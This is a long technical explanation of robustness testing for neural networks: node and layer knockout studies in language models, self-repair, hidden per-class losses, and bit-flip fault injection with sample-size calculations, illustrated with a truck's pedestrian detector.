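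Language models also use residual connections. *PIP* (2025), a pruning study, reports the perplexity of OPT models without the layers that its method ranks as least critical.

| Model | Intact | 12.5% removed | About 21% removed | About 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 16.9 | 20.4 | 38.7 | 98.9 |
| OPT-2.7B | 15.2 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 13.2 | 15.6 | 19.8 | 35.3 |

Removing an eighth of the layers raises each model's perplexity by 19% to 28%, and perplexity climbs faster as more layers are removed. With about 30% removed, it is almost six times its original value in the smallest model and 2.7 times in the largest. These are the layers that the model can best do without, so removing random layers would probably do more damage.

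Retraining reduces the damage from removing layers, as it did for channels. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) removed layers from language models, then trained them to turn text into numerical summaries for search and comparison. The models lost little quality with 30–50% of the model removed, but quality fell sharply once only about a billion weights remained. The number of weights left predicted quality better than the share of layers left. These results give little evidence about whether a language model would keep writing well without the same layers, because the models were retrained for a new and narrower task.

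### Three nodes in a model with 72 billion weights

Residual connections may suggest that a large language model can survive almost any small loss. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found the opposite for a few particular nodes. In October 2025 they reported that zeroing 3 nodes in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, or 7 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, destroyed the models' ability to produce language. They located the nodes as follows:

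1. They gave the model a passage of 30 tokens from Wikipedia and recorded the activation of every node.
2. They added random noise to the numbers that represent the passage inside the model and recorded the activations again. They did this 100 times.
3. They ranked the nodes by how much their activations changed on average.
4. They zeroed the first node on the list, then the first two, then the first three, and measured perplexity each time. They stopped once it had reached ten times its original value.

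Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.23 to about 22,400 in the Qwen model and from 5.41 to 3.86 million in the Llama model. The Llama figure is larger than the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the damaged model predicted text worse than uniform random guessing. The rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude that the abstract reports next to the 72-billion-weight model occurred in Gemma-7B, a much smaller model that also failed after the loss of three nodes.

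Both large models then scored zero on all seven benchmarks because they produced no usable text. Guessing would have earned some points on one multiple-choice test, but its scoring accepted only replies in the exact form "The answer is (X)". Asked for the capital of France, the Llama model returned a string of backslashes, and the Qwen model returned a jumble of symbols and Chinese characters. A simple check on the output would catch this failure.

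Qin and colleagues zeroed random nodes in three models of about 70 billion weights, averaging ten draws each time. Perplexity rose slowly and modestly up to 1,000 nodes, so random sets as small as the critical ones made almost no difference. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 100 random draws of ten nodes from one type of weight matrix left perplexity at 17.92. With 1,000 nodes the average was 112.8 and the standard deviation 191.4, so a few of the draws must have done far more damage than the rest, which the average alone would not show.

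The critical nodes also have to be removed together to cause severe damage. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has four, and any one of them can largely compensate for the loss of the other three. The intact model's perplexity was 17.9. It stayed below 18.5 with any one of the four removed and below 25 with any three removed, but rose to about 1.6 million with all four removed.

This is why testers find nothing with random knockout. If a tester removes a random 10% of all nodes, the chance of removing all four critical ones is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Removing a random half of the nodes removes all four only once in 16 attempts, and by then the model would have failed for other reasons. A tester worried about attackers has to search for the worst case, as with the timing of a fault.

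An attacker would not need the exact model in the truck to run that search. Qin and colleagues zeroed the same three positions in the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, and the seven Llama positions in two base models of the same family, and all three models collapsed. A model adapted from a public one probably has the same critical nodes.

### How much of a critical node has to survive

Qin and colleagues also changed the strength of the seven nodes in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct instead of removing them.

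| Activation of the seven nodes | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.54 |
| 80% of normal | 5.52 |
| 50% of normal | 6.09 |
| 30% of normal | 2,194 |
| Zero | 3,850,230 |
| Normal size, opposite sign | 25.8 |
| Five times normal | 1,296 |

The model still worked with 50% of the signal but failed by the time it was reduced to 30%. Reversing the signal's sign did much less harm than setting the signal to zero, which suggests that the size of these activations matters more than their direction.

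That would fit the huge values that Sun and colleagues described. Most of Qin's critical nodes lie in the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token separately, and *House of Cards* (2024) traces the huge values to the same part. Language models rescale the numbers between steps according to their overall size, which a few huge values dominate whatever their sign. If those values vanish, all the others are rescaled differently. Qin and colleagues tested a related idea by removing the rescaling from one layer at a time in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the model still collapsed. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because all the other layers kept rescaling.

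A milder intervention had a similar outcome. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) studies attention sinks, which are tokens (often the first in a text) that receive a large share of the model's attention in the layers after the huge values appear. Weakening the sinks moderately improved results, while removing them completely made the model worse.

Qin and colleagues did not try replacing the critical nodes' outputs with their mean values. If those nodes only supply a constant, this replacement would have left the models intact, and the finding would be more about a missing constant than about lost knowledge.

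### Repeat studies and disagreements

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for nodes with consistently high activations across four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 90 such nodes reduced the scores on all four kinds of task to zero, while zeroing 90 random nodes lowered the general-knowledge score only from 0.713 to 0.706. The model also collapsed when they replaced the 90 activations with their averages over a response, and when they replaced them with their values at the first generated token.

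The apparent contradiction with Sun and colleagues arises because the two experiments held different things constant. Sun and colleagues changed a handful of values only at the tokens where those values occur. Ji and colleagues held 90 nodes at fixed values throughout the response, which erased all variation between tokens. Mean replacement is harmless when a node's variation carries no information, and Ji's result indicates that the variation in these nodes does carry information. A test report should therefore state whether the mean covers one token position or a whole response.

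The two searches for critical nodes also disagree about how many there are.

| Model | Critical nodes, Qin and colleagues | Critical nodes, Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10 | 1,077 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3 | 2,090 |

Part of the gap comes from the stopping rule, since Qin and colleagues stopped at a tenfold rise in perplexity and Ji and colleagues looked for collapse on their benchmarks. The ranking method also matters. In Qin's tests on models of about 70 billion weights, removing 1,000 nodes ranked by activation size did not cause a collapse. Neither method tries every combination of nodes, so each number is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest harmful set. The shares of nodes the two groups report are even harder to compare, because Qin's figures imply about 226 million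 nodes in Llama-3-8B, whereas Ji and colleagues count 1.2 million in Llama-3.1-8B, a model of the same size.

The severity of collapse varies with the model and the measure. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct needed 45 nodes removed for a tenfold rise in perplexity, and Qin and colleagues did not reach a hundredfold rise with 1,000. In Ji's tests on Qwen3-8B, all four benchmark scores fell to zero while perplexity on web text rose only from 15.74 to 19.53, so a tester who measured only perplexity would have passed the model. Removing the same number of random nodes lowered the model's mathematics score from 0.942 to 0.638, so whether random removal is harmless, as is usually claimed, also depends on the task.

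Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, checked a related claim about "super weights", single stored numbers whose removal is said to ruin a model. All five models collapsed when they zeroed positions that earlier researchers had published. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose 3,663-fold, and accuracy on four-option school science questions fell to 27%, about chance. Zeroing the largest weights in five other models had no effect.

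They conclude that the effect is not universal. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that a weight's size is a poor guide to whether it is critical. Qin and colleagues raised perplexity 32-fold by removing 11 nodes from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, one of the five models they found unaffected, so failing to find a weak point may only mean that the search was poor.

*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2025) tested two models that describe photographs. Removing five nodes from LLaVA-1.5-7b was enough to cause collapse for all ten kinds of object tested, and the model then ended its answers without writing anything. InstructBLIP, which is the same size, collapsed only after 1,200 to 10,600 nodes were removed, depending on the object. Lu and colleagues ranked the nodes differently for the two models, so the gap may be due as much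 to the ranking as to the models.

In both models the critical nodes were mostly in the part that produces language. Removing nodes from the parts that process the image worsened the models' understanding of the picture but did not cause collapse. Lu and colleagues give the worst case of such a failure as a fluent description of a cat when the photograph shows a car, which would be a silent failure in the truck's detector.

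## When a node removal test misleads

Removing an important node may change nothing, because another node carries the same signal or because later layers compensate for the loss. Even obvious damage may not show what the node was for. Testers can find signs of most of these errors if they record more than overall accuracy.

### Two nodes with the same signal

Suppose that two nodes in the truck's detector, A and B, both have an activation of 1 when a person stands in the road and 0 otherwise. The next node computes

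score = 2A + 2B − 1

and the detector reports a person whenever the score is above zero.

| Nodes removed | Score with a person in the road | Does the detector report the person? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes |
| B | 1 | Yes |
| A and B | −1 | No |

A tester who removes one node at a time and records only the decision will list both nodes as unimportant. If a developer then prunes both, or one fault disables both, the detector stops reporting people. Testers should also record the score, which fell from 3 to 1 with either node missing and so would have shown that both matter.

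Some backups are harder to find because they do nothing until the main part fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied a known example in the 2019 language model GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete a sentence in which John gives a drink to somebody, and Mary is the only other person mentioned. Three attention heads contribute most to the answer "Mary". Removing all three reduces the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together.

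Gong and colleagues also prove that no measurement of a single part in the intact network is guaranteed to distinguish such a backup from a useless part. The proof covers the part's activation, its influence on the output and the effect of removing it alone. To be sure which it is, a tester has to damage another part of the network first.

### Removing nodes in groups

The direct remedy is to remove nodes together, as Meyes and colleagues did with pairs. If D is the damage from a removal, the interaction between A and B is

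I(A, B) = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

A positive value means that each node can compensate for the loss of the other. If a missed person counts as damage of 1, the interaction in the truck example is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Gong and colleagues avoid testing most of these combinations by starting from a group of heads already known to be important. They measure the effect of removing each other head twice, once with the known group in place and once with it removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. With a known group of three, this takes two runs through the test data for each of the other 141 heads and two reference runs, or 284 in total.

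Given a random one of the eight backups and a random other head, this ranking puts the backup higher 94% of the time. The best method that looks only at the intact model does so 67% of the time. Starting from other groups of three heads that did similar damage lowered the ranking's figure to about 40%, which is worse than guessing. The method therefore finds the backups of one group, and a tester who starts from the wrong group will miss them.

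### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the credit for a result among the parts that produced it. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in the 1950s, in game theory, to divide a coalition's winnings. Let v(S) be the network's accuracy when only the nodes in the set S are working. The tester starts with no working nodes, switches them on one at a time in some order, and notes how much v rises when node A joins. A's Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders.

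For the two nodes in the truck, v is 0 with neither node and 1 with either or both. Each node adds 1 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so each gets ½. Removing one node at a time gave both zero.

The exact calculation requires testing every subset of the nodes. A layer of 20 nodes has 1,048,576 subsets, and a layer of 4,000 has far more than any computer could test. Testers can use a random sample of orderings instead, but 1,000 orderings of 4,000 nodes take four million runs. At one second per run, that is about 46 days. Measuring whole channels or layers takes fewer runs but gives a coarser answer.

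Shapley values also don't distinguish redundant nodes from nodes that do separate parts of the job. Suppose that two other nodes each recognise a different half of the pedestrians. Each gets a Shapley value of ½, just like A and B, but losing either of them makes the detector miss half the pedestrians, while losing only A or only B has no effect. Many of the averaged cases are also networks with most of their nodes switched off, which is unlikely to happen in a damaged truck. Shapley values are useful for choosing which nodes to test further, but the tester still has to remove those nodes singly and together.

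### Later layers compensate

Networks can also compensate without a dedicated backup, which researchers call self-repair and have studied mostly in language models. Before a language model gives probabilities, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Residual connections add up the outputs of all layers, so a researcher can calculate each layer's direct contribution to the chosen token's logit. If nothing compensated, removing a layer would lower that logit by at least about the layer's direct contribution.

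McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed layers one at a time from a model with 7 billion weights by replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts. They tested the model on 1,209 prompts about facts. Later layers compensated most when a middle layer was removed, restoring about 70% of the lost score. Some later attention layers contributed more than before, and some later feed-forward layers, which normally push the leading token's score down, pushed it down less. Earlier researchers had suspected that such backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random nodes. McGrath and colleagues rule this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout.

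Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and used ordinary text in place of factual prompts. Their measure is

self-repair = change in the output score − change in the head's own contribution

If removing a head that contributed 0.5 to the score lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Researchers have found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model did better without the head. An average repair rate therefore cannot reliably predict what will happen on a particular input.

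Some of the repair is a by-product of rescaling by overall size. Removing a head usually makes the model's running total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every other contribution comes out slightly larger. Suppose a token has a score of 15, the removed head contributed 0.5 of it, and the divisor shrinks by about 2%. The rest of the score then grows by about 0.3, which offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

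### Is it really repair?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating parts were already counteracting the removed part, and that removal merely ends this counteraction. The word "repair" suggests instead that the model responds to damage. If one node adds 1.0 to a score and a later node reacts to it by subtracting 0.7, removing the first node also ends the subtraction. The score falls by only 0.3, although nothing has been repaired.

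They tested this on four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two nodes carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They changed the strength of these nodes' signal in steps, from normal through neutral to the signal for the opposite verdict, rather than only switching the nodes off. Of 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 68 changed their contribution in proportion to it, and 52 of those opposed it. If a part became active only when the signal disappeared, its contribution would have stayed flat at first and then jumped. Straight lines fitted to three of the steps also predicted the steps in between fairly well.

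In the same experiments, the division by overall size explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda found. The two results are hard to compare because Ahmad and colleagues replaced a node's value with its value on the opposite statement, while Rushing and Nanda inserted a head's output from unrelated text. Ahmad and colleagues also studied only one task and one position in the text, so their account may not hold for longer answers.

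Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related kind of opposition between layers in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two layers' outputs point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and a layer adjusted its correction when the previous layer's output became stronger or weaker. They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and cite work on image transformers where layers reinforce each other. The truck's detector may therefore have less of this compensation than a language model.

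How much compensation a tester can count on depends on which explanation is right. A true backup could replace the whole loss, but a part that only stops subtracting can restore no more than it subtracted in the intact network.

### Larger models may compensate less

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models trained on the same data. The task was again to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. In each model, they removed attention heads that supply the name until the heads' lost contribution was about 0.8, then measured how much of that loss reached the output.

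| Weights in the model | Contribution removed | Loss at the output | Share of the loss that reached the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.797 | −0.067 | None (slight gain) |
| 1 billion | 0.795 | −0.226 | None (gain) |
| 1.4 billion | 0.756 | −0.027 | None (slight gain) |
| 2.8 billion | 0.888 | 0.476 | 54% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.829 | 0.561 | 68% |
| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.581 | 68% |

A tester who looked only at the output would conclude that the three smallest models hardly used these heads. When Gupta and colleagues held the compensating heads at their normal outputs, the loss in the smallest model rose from −0.067 to 0.728, close to the full amount removed. The smallest model has more opposition that can be lifted, since certain heads in it subtract about 25% of the final preference for the right name, compared with about 5% in the largest.

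The layer removals in OPT models described earlier harmed the largest model least, which seems to conflict with the result from Gupta and colleagues. But those tests removed the layers the models could best do without and measured general text prediction, whereas Gupta and colleagues removed the heads that did one particular job. A large model may have more parts to spare and still be worse at compensating for the loss of a specialised one. The result from Gupta and colleagues comes from a single task with templated sentences, so it is too narrow to show that large models are generally more fragile, but it is a reason to repeat knockout tests whenever the model changes size.

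A tester can detect compensation by running each removal twice, first letting the rest of the network respond freely, then holding the later parts at the values they had in the intact network. The second run shows what the removed part contributed, and the difference between the two results shows how much the other parts compensated. The first run is the one to use for judging whether a damaged truck can drive, because the compensation would also happen in the field. The second is needed only to find out how important a part was.

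### Averages hide losses

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 image classifiers from scratch at each of several levels of pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. They checked whether each ImageNet class gained or lost accuracy by a different amount from the network as a whole, and whether the label that most of the 30 networks gave a validation image changed with pruning.

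| Change to the networks | Overall accuracy | Classes that shifted significantly | Images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights stored in 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |

Removing half of the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it shifted the accuracy of 170 classes relative to the average. Some of these classes gained, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

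The smaller numbers in the table should be read with some caution. Hooker and colleagues called a shift significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. With 1,000 classes, chance would produce about 50 "significant" shifts even if pruning affected every class equally. The 68 classes at 30% pruning are barely above that, while 372 and 637 are far above it. The counts of changed labels also need a comparison. Storing the weights with less precision hardly affected accuracy but changed 2,019 labels, almost as many as pruning half the weights. Many of these images may be close calls on which the networks' majority switches easily.

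The affected images were difficult even for the unpruned networks, which classified only 39.81% of them correctly, compared with 76.75% of all images. In a study with 85 people, participants judged that 44% of the affected images required telling apart very similar categories, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. They also judged that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. Some of the apparent forgetting therefore comes from faults in the test set. Correcting the labels before a knockout test would remove part of it, and the remaining errors would better reflect the hard cases that matter on the road, such as a person half hidden behind a vehicle.

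These networks lost their weights gradually during training, so the remaining weights could adapt. A network damaged after training can't adapt in this way, so its hidden losses may be larger or fall on different classes.

A tester can reveal such losses by comparing the intact and damaged detectors image by image. Suppose the intact detector gets 900 of 1,000 images right and the damaged one gets 895 right. The damaged detector may have lost 5 and gained none, or it may have lost 60 and gained 55. The overall drop is half a percentage point in both cases, but if most of the 60 lost images show people at night, the damage has made the detector dangerous. The report should therefore give losses and gains separately, and break the losses down by class and by conditions such as darkness or distance. Each group needs enough test images for its results to be reliable.

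Damage can also hurt a network more when its inputs are poor. Hooker and colleagues found that heavily pruned networks lost more accuracy than unpruned ones on images with added blur, noise or fog. Pravin and colleagues repeated their weight removals on images they had altered to fool the network, which can reveal weights that matter only on difficult inputs. For the truck, a knockout test in clear daylight may overstate how well the damaged detector would work in dust.

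### Damage does not reveal function

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried removal tests on a machine that people already understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the 6502, a processor found in early home computers and game consoles, and ran three games on it: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time and noted which games still started. Nearly half of the transistors made no difference, and nearly half stopped all three games. The rest stopped only one or two.

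An experimenter who did not know the chip might announce the discovery of "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording point out that this would be badly wrong, because the transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, and one game happens to need a job that the others don't. The data are accurate, but the mistake is naming a part after the behaviour that its loss disturbs.

A developer could easily make the same mistake with the truck's detector. Removing a node might make the detector miss cyclists because the node responds to thin vertical edges, which also occur on fence posts and road signs. A developer who labels it the "cyclist node" and protects it may leave the detector just as vulnerable to the loss of other nodes it needs to detect cyclists. A removal test can also mislead when removing a part improves the result. The heads that lower the right name's score in Gupta's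 models look harmful in such a test, but Gupta and colleagues suspect that they correct earlier layers that favour the name too strongly.

The comparison with a chip has two weak points. Engineers designed the 6502 with few spare parts, while training often spreads a job over many nodes, so the proportion of harmless removals may be very different in a neural network. The experiment also measured behaviour by whole games. If Jonas and Kording had tested single operations, such as adding two numbers, they would probably have found the transistors that do the adding much more directly. Testing single operations helps less with a trained network, because nobody has a list of the operations it performs.

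Rushing and Nanda warn that removing a node can also put a network into an internal state that no input would produce. Training did not prepare the network for that state, so it may react erratically, and researchers may learn little about how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda suggest replacing the node's output with a value other than zero, or keeping the divisor in the final normalization step fixed. Neither remedy suits a test meant to imitate a dead part.

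### Random removal misses the worst case

Random removal almost never hits all the critical nodes of a large language model, and even in a targeted search the model can seem robust until the last step. Qin and colleagues removed three critical nodes one after another from a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights and asked it for the capital of France.

| Nodes removed | Probability of "Paris" | Rank of "Paris" among possible next tokens |
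|---|---|---|
| First | 73.8% | 1 |
| First and second | 45.7% | 1 |
| All three | 0.0005% | 30,698 |

A tester who checked only the answer would have stopped after two removals and reported that the model could cope with losing nodes. The falling probability was the only sign of trouble. Testers should therefore record the margin between the best answer and the next best, and continue a search for several steps after the margin starts to shrink.

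Gupta and colleagues show a way to test unlucky random removals. For each model, they drew as many as 200,000 random selections of half the attention heads and looked for those that included the most heads doing the task. Drawing a selection takes almost no computing, and the model only has to run with the few worst ones switched off. Larger models compensated less for these unlucky selections, while ordinary random selections showed no steady trend with size. The search only works if the tester already has a list of important heads, which removing heads one at a time can partly supply.

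### A clean knockout resembles few real faults

A standard knockout test makes the chosen nodes send exactly zero on every input throughout the run. Few faults on the truck's list behave this way. A scrambled file changes stored numbers by irregular amounts, and an overheating chip may produce errors for a few seconds and then recover. A fault in one block of memory affects the nodes stored there, which may be unrelated or may make up an entire channel.

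A weakened part can also behave differently from a missing one. In a separate experiment on the smallest Pythia model, Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads very coarsely instead of removing them. The heads' combined contribution to the right name fell by 1.70, but the output fell by only 0.54. The heads still worked, but badly, and the rest of the model made up for about two thirds of the loss. A damaged part can also send the opposite of its normal signal, which is a larger change than sending no signal. When Ahmad and colleagues moved the signal past neutral to its opposite, the later parts kept responding in proportion, so a test that stops at neutral covers only half of that range.

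Testers can make a knockout test more like real damage by removing nodes in the groups the computer stores them in, and by weakening or reversing nodes as well as silencing them. Even then, the test does not estimate how often a particular fault will occur. A detector that survives 95% of random removals may not survive 95% of battle damage, because the nodes a shell fragment disables are not a random sample.

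### Uses that survive these problems

A removal test is more reliable when it finds a failure than when it finds none. If disabling one channel makes the detector miss people, that channel is a single point of failure, whatever its normal function and however the other nodes compensate. Engineers can then store a second copy of the channel's weights, regularly check the weights against a stored checksum, or retrain the network to depend less on the channel. If disabling each channel in turn causes no such failure, the result covers only the loss of single channels on those test images.

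Comparing two versions of a network also works well, because many errors affect both versions in a similar way. Suppose a software update improves the intact detector's accuracy from 92% to 93%. The tester disables each of the 500 channels in turn in both versions, using the same images and replacement value. In the old version, no removal lowers the detection of people by more than two percentage points, while in the new version three removals lower it by more than ten. The update has introduced weak points that don't show up in the accuracy figure, and the developers should look at them before the truck drives.

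If the new version was adapted from the old one, a tester can compare each channel with the same channel in the old version. If it was trained from scratch, a channel with the same number may have an unrelated function, so the tester has to compare the worst results and the spread of results across all channels instead. Later layers can also compensate for damage differently in the two versions, particularly if the new one is much larger. A smaller loss at the output may then mean that the new version compensates better or that it relies less on the removed part. Repeating the removals with the later layers held at their normal values separates the two explanations.

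## Corrupting stored weights and computations

Node knockout silences a node without changing its stored weights. Real damage to the truck's detector more often begins in the bits (zeros and ones) that store its weights and represent the numbers in its calculations. A failing disk can change part of the model file. Radiation, heat or an unstable supply voltage can change the copy in memory, or a number halfway through a multiplication. The detector usually keeps running, because few programs check whether the weights have changed since training.

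How long an error lasts depends on where it occurs. An error in the weight file returns each time the program starts, until someone replaces the file with a clean copy. An error in memory lasts until the program reloads the weights. An error in a single multiplication affects one image, unless the circuit is defective and repeats the error every time the chip uses it.

If the disk loses the start of the weight file, where the program expects to find the list of layers and their sizes, the detector will probably not start. Damage further in is much harder to notice, since almost any pattern of bits is a valid weight. Disk damage also tends to come in blocks. Many disks store data in blocks of 4,096 bytes, so one bad block holds 1,024 neighbouring 32-bit weights or 4,096 8-bit ones, mostly from the same layer. Flipping single bits scattered across the file therefore simulates radiation rather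 than a bad disk.

### What one flipped bit does

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a whole number E, and 23 fraction bits that form a whole number F. Except at the extremes of E,

value = (−1)ˢ × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F / 2²³)

The weight 0.5 has s = 0, E = 126 and F = 0. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to E, so the weight becomes 2¹²⁷. Flipping the last fraction bit adds only 2⁻²⁴ to the weight.

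Many chips in vehicles and cameras instead use 8-bit integers, which range from −128 to 127. The top bit counts as −128, so flipping it turns 3 into 3 − 128 = −125.

| Stored number | Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in 32-bit floating point | Last fraction bit | 0.50000006, a change of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.5 in 32-bit floating point | Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| 0.5 in 32-bit floating point | Second-highest exponent bit | About 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰, in effect zero |
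| 0.5 in 32-bit floating point | Top exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 0.5 in 32-bit floating point | Sign bit | −0.5 |
| 3 as an 8-bit integer | Last bit | 2 |
| 3 as an 8-bit integer | Sign bit | −125 |

Suppose the weight of 0.5 multiplies an input of 0.6. The damage raises its contribution to the node's sum from 0.3 to about 10³⁸. The node passes this number on, and the correct contributions become negligible in every later node that receives it, so the network's answer hardly depends on the image any more. If the weight had been −0.5, the sum would have been about −10³⁸ and the function max(0, sum) would have returned zero, which has the same effect as knocking out that one node.

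A bit flip in an 8-bit weight can cause a large but limited error. The program multiplies the stored integer by a scale to get the real weight, so with a scale of 0.01, a flip that turns 3 into −125 changes the weight from 0.03 to −1.25. An error in the scale itself changes every weight that uses it, often a whole channel.

Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAPID-DNN* that flips in the sign bit and the higher bits usually do the most harm. But Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, cite work on small 8-bit networks in which, for a large share of the bit pairs compared, flipping the higher bit did no more harm than flipping the lower one, because later steps in the network masked the larger error. A test that flips only the top bits can therefore miss some of the damage.

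### Random errors and the worst single bit

Researchers began to measure these effects systematically in the late 2010s. Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) built *Ares*, a tool that injects bit errors into a network at a chosen rate and measures the remaining accuracy. They found that the tolerable error rate varied by orders of magnitude between models, layer types and structures, so the rate measured for one network cannot be assumed to hold for another.

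A year later, in *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) flipped single bits in the weights of 19 image classifiers. They tested every bit of every weight in the eight smallest networks and selected bits in the others. On average, about half of the weights had at least one bit whose flip lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10%. Every network also had weights for which one flip lowered accuracy by more than 90%. They called this graceless degradation.

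Most of the harm came from positive weights that suddenly grew, as expected from the arithmetic above. When Hong and colleagues replaced max(0, sum) in one network with a function that lets negative values through, negative weights could do harm too, and the share of vulnerable weights rose from 50% to 99%. Dropout gave almost no protection, because it prepares a network for missing nodes, and a flipped exponent bit instead produces a node whose output overwhelms all the others.

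Even if half of the weights are vulnerable, an accidental bit flip is unlikely to do serious harm. If each of those weights has one dangerous bit out of 32, about 1.6% of all possible flips are dangerous, so a random flip does serious harm roughly once in 64 times. An attacker who can choose which bit to flip can do serious harm every time.

Hong and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of 2.5 million weights reduced accuracy by less than 5%. At a rate of 1.6%, 2,600 random flips in 32-bit weights would include about 40 dangerous ones. The earlier network probably used another number format, or the experiment introduced a different type of error. A test report should give the number format and the type of error, since the same number of errors can be harmless in one format and very damaging in another.

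### How many faults to inject

For a small network, a tester can try every stuck-bit fault in the weights. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues did this in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* for ResNet-20, an image classifier with 268,346 weights. Each weight has 32 bits, and each bit can be stuck at 0 or 1, which makes 17,174,144 possible faults. They ran 10,000 test images for each fault, which took about 37 days in total.

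Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues found in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks* that 1.16% of stuck-at faults in ResNet-20's weights changed the network's top prediction. The rate was 1.11% for MobileNetV2, which has 141 million possible faults. Half of all stuck-at faults change nothing, because the bit already has the value at which it sticks, so the rate for ResNet-20 is about 2.3% among faults that alter a weight.

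Larger networks need a sample. Testers usually calculate its size with a formula that Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, proposed for integrated circuits, at a time when published campaigns injected random faults without giving the uncertainty of the result:

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t²p(1 − p)))

Here n is the number of faults to inject, N the number of possible faults, e the margin of error, and p the expected share of faults that cause a failure. The constant t depends on the confidence level and is 2.58 for 99%. A tester who knows nothing about p sets it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For ResNet-20 with a margin of 1%:

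1. t²p(1 − p) = 2.58² × 0.25 = 1.6641
2. e²(N − 1) = 0.0001 × 17,174,143 = 1,717.4
3. n = 17,174,144 / (1 + 1,717.4 / 1.6641) ≈ 16,625

At the speed of the full campaign, 16,625 injections would take less than an hour. The number of injections needed barely depends on the size of the network. MobileNetV2 needs 16,639, and no network needs more than 16,641.

### What the sample cannot find

The formula gives the number of injections needed to estimate how often a random fault causes a failure. It does not help a tester who wants to know whether a disastrous fault exists. Suppose a network has ten million bits, ten of which are critical. The formula gives about 16,600 injections, or 0.17% of the bits. The chance that this sample includes any critical bit is 1 − (1 − 0.00166)¹⁰, or about 1.6%. For a 95% chance of hitting at least one, the tester would have to flip about 2.6 million bits.

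In the other 98% of cases, the tester sees no failures and reports a failure rate of zero, plus or minus one percentage point. This is correct, since the true rate is 0.0001%, but it is of little use. Even with a more precise calculation for samples without failures, the tester can conclude only, with 99% confidence, that at most about 2,800 of the ten million bits are critical after 16,600 injections.

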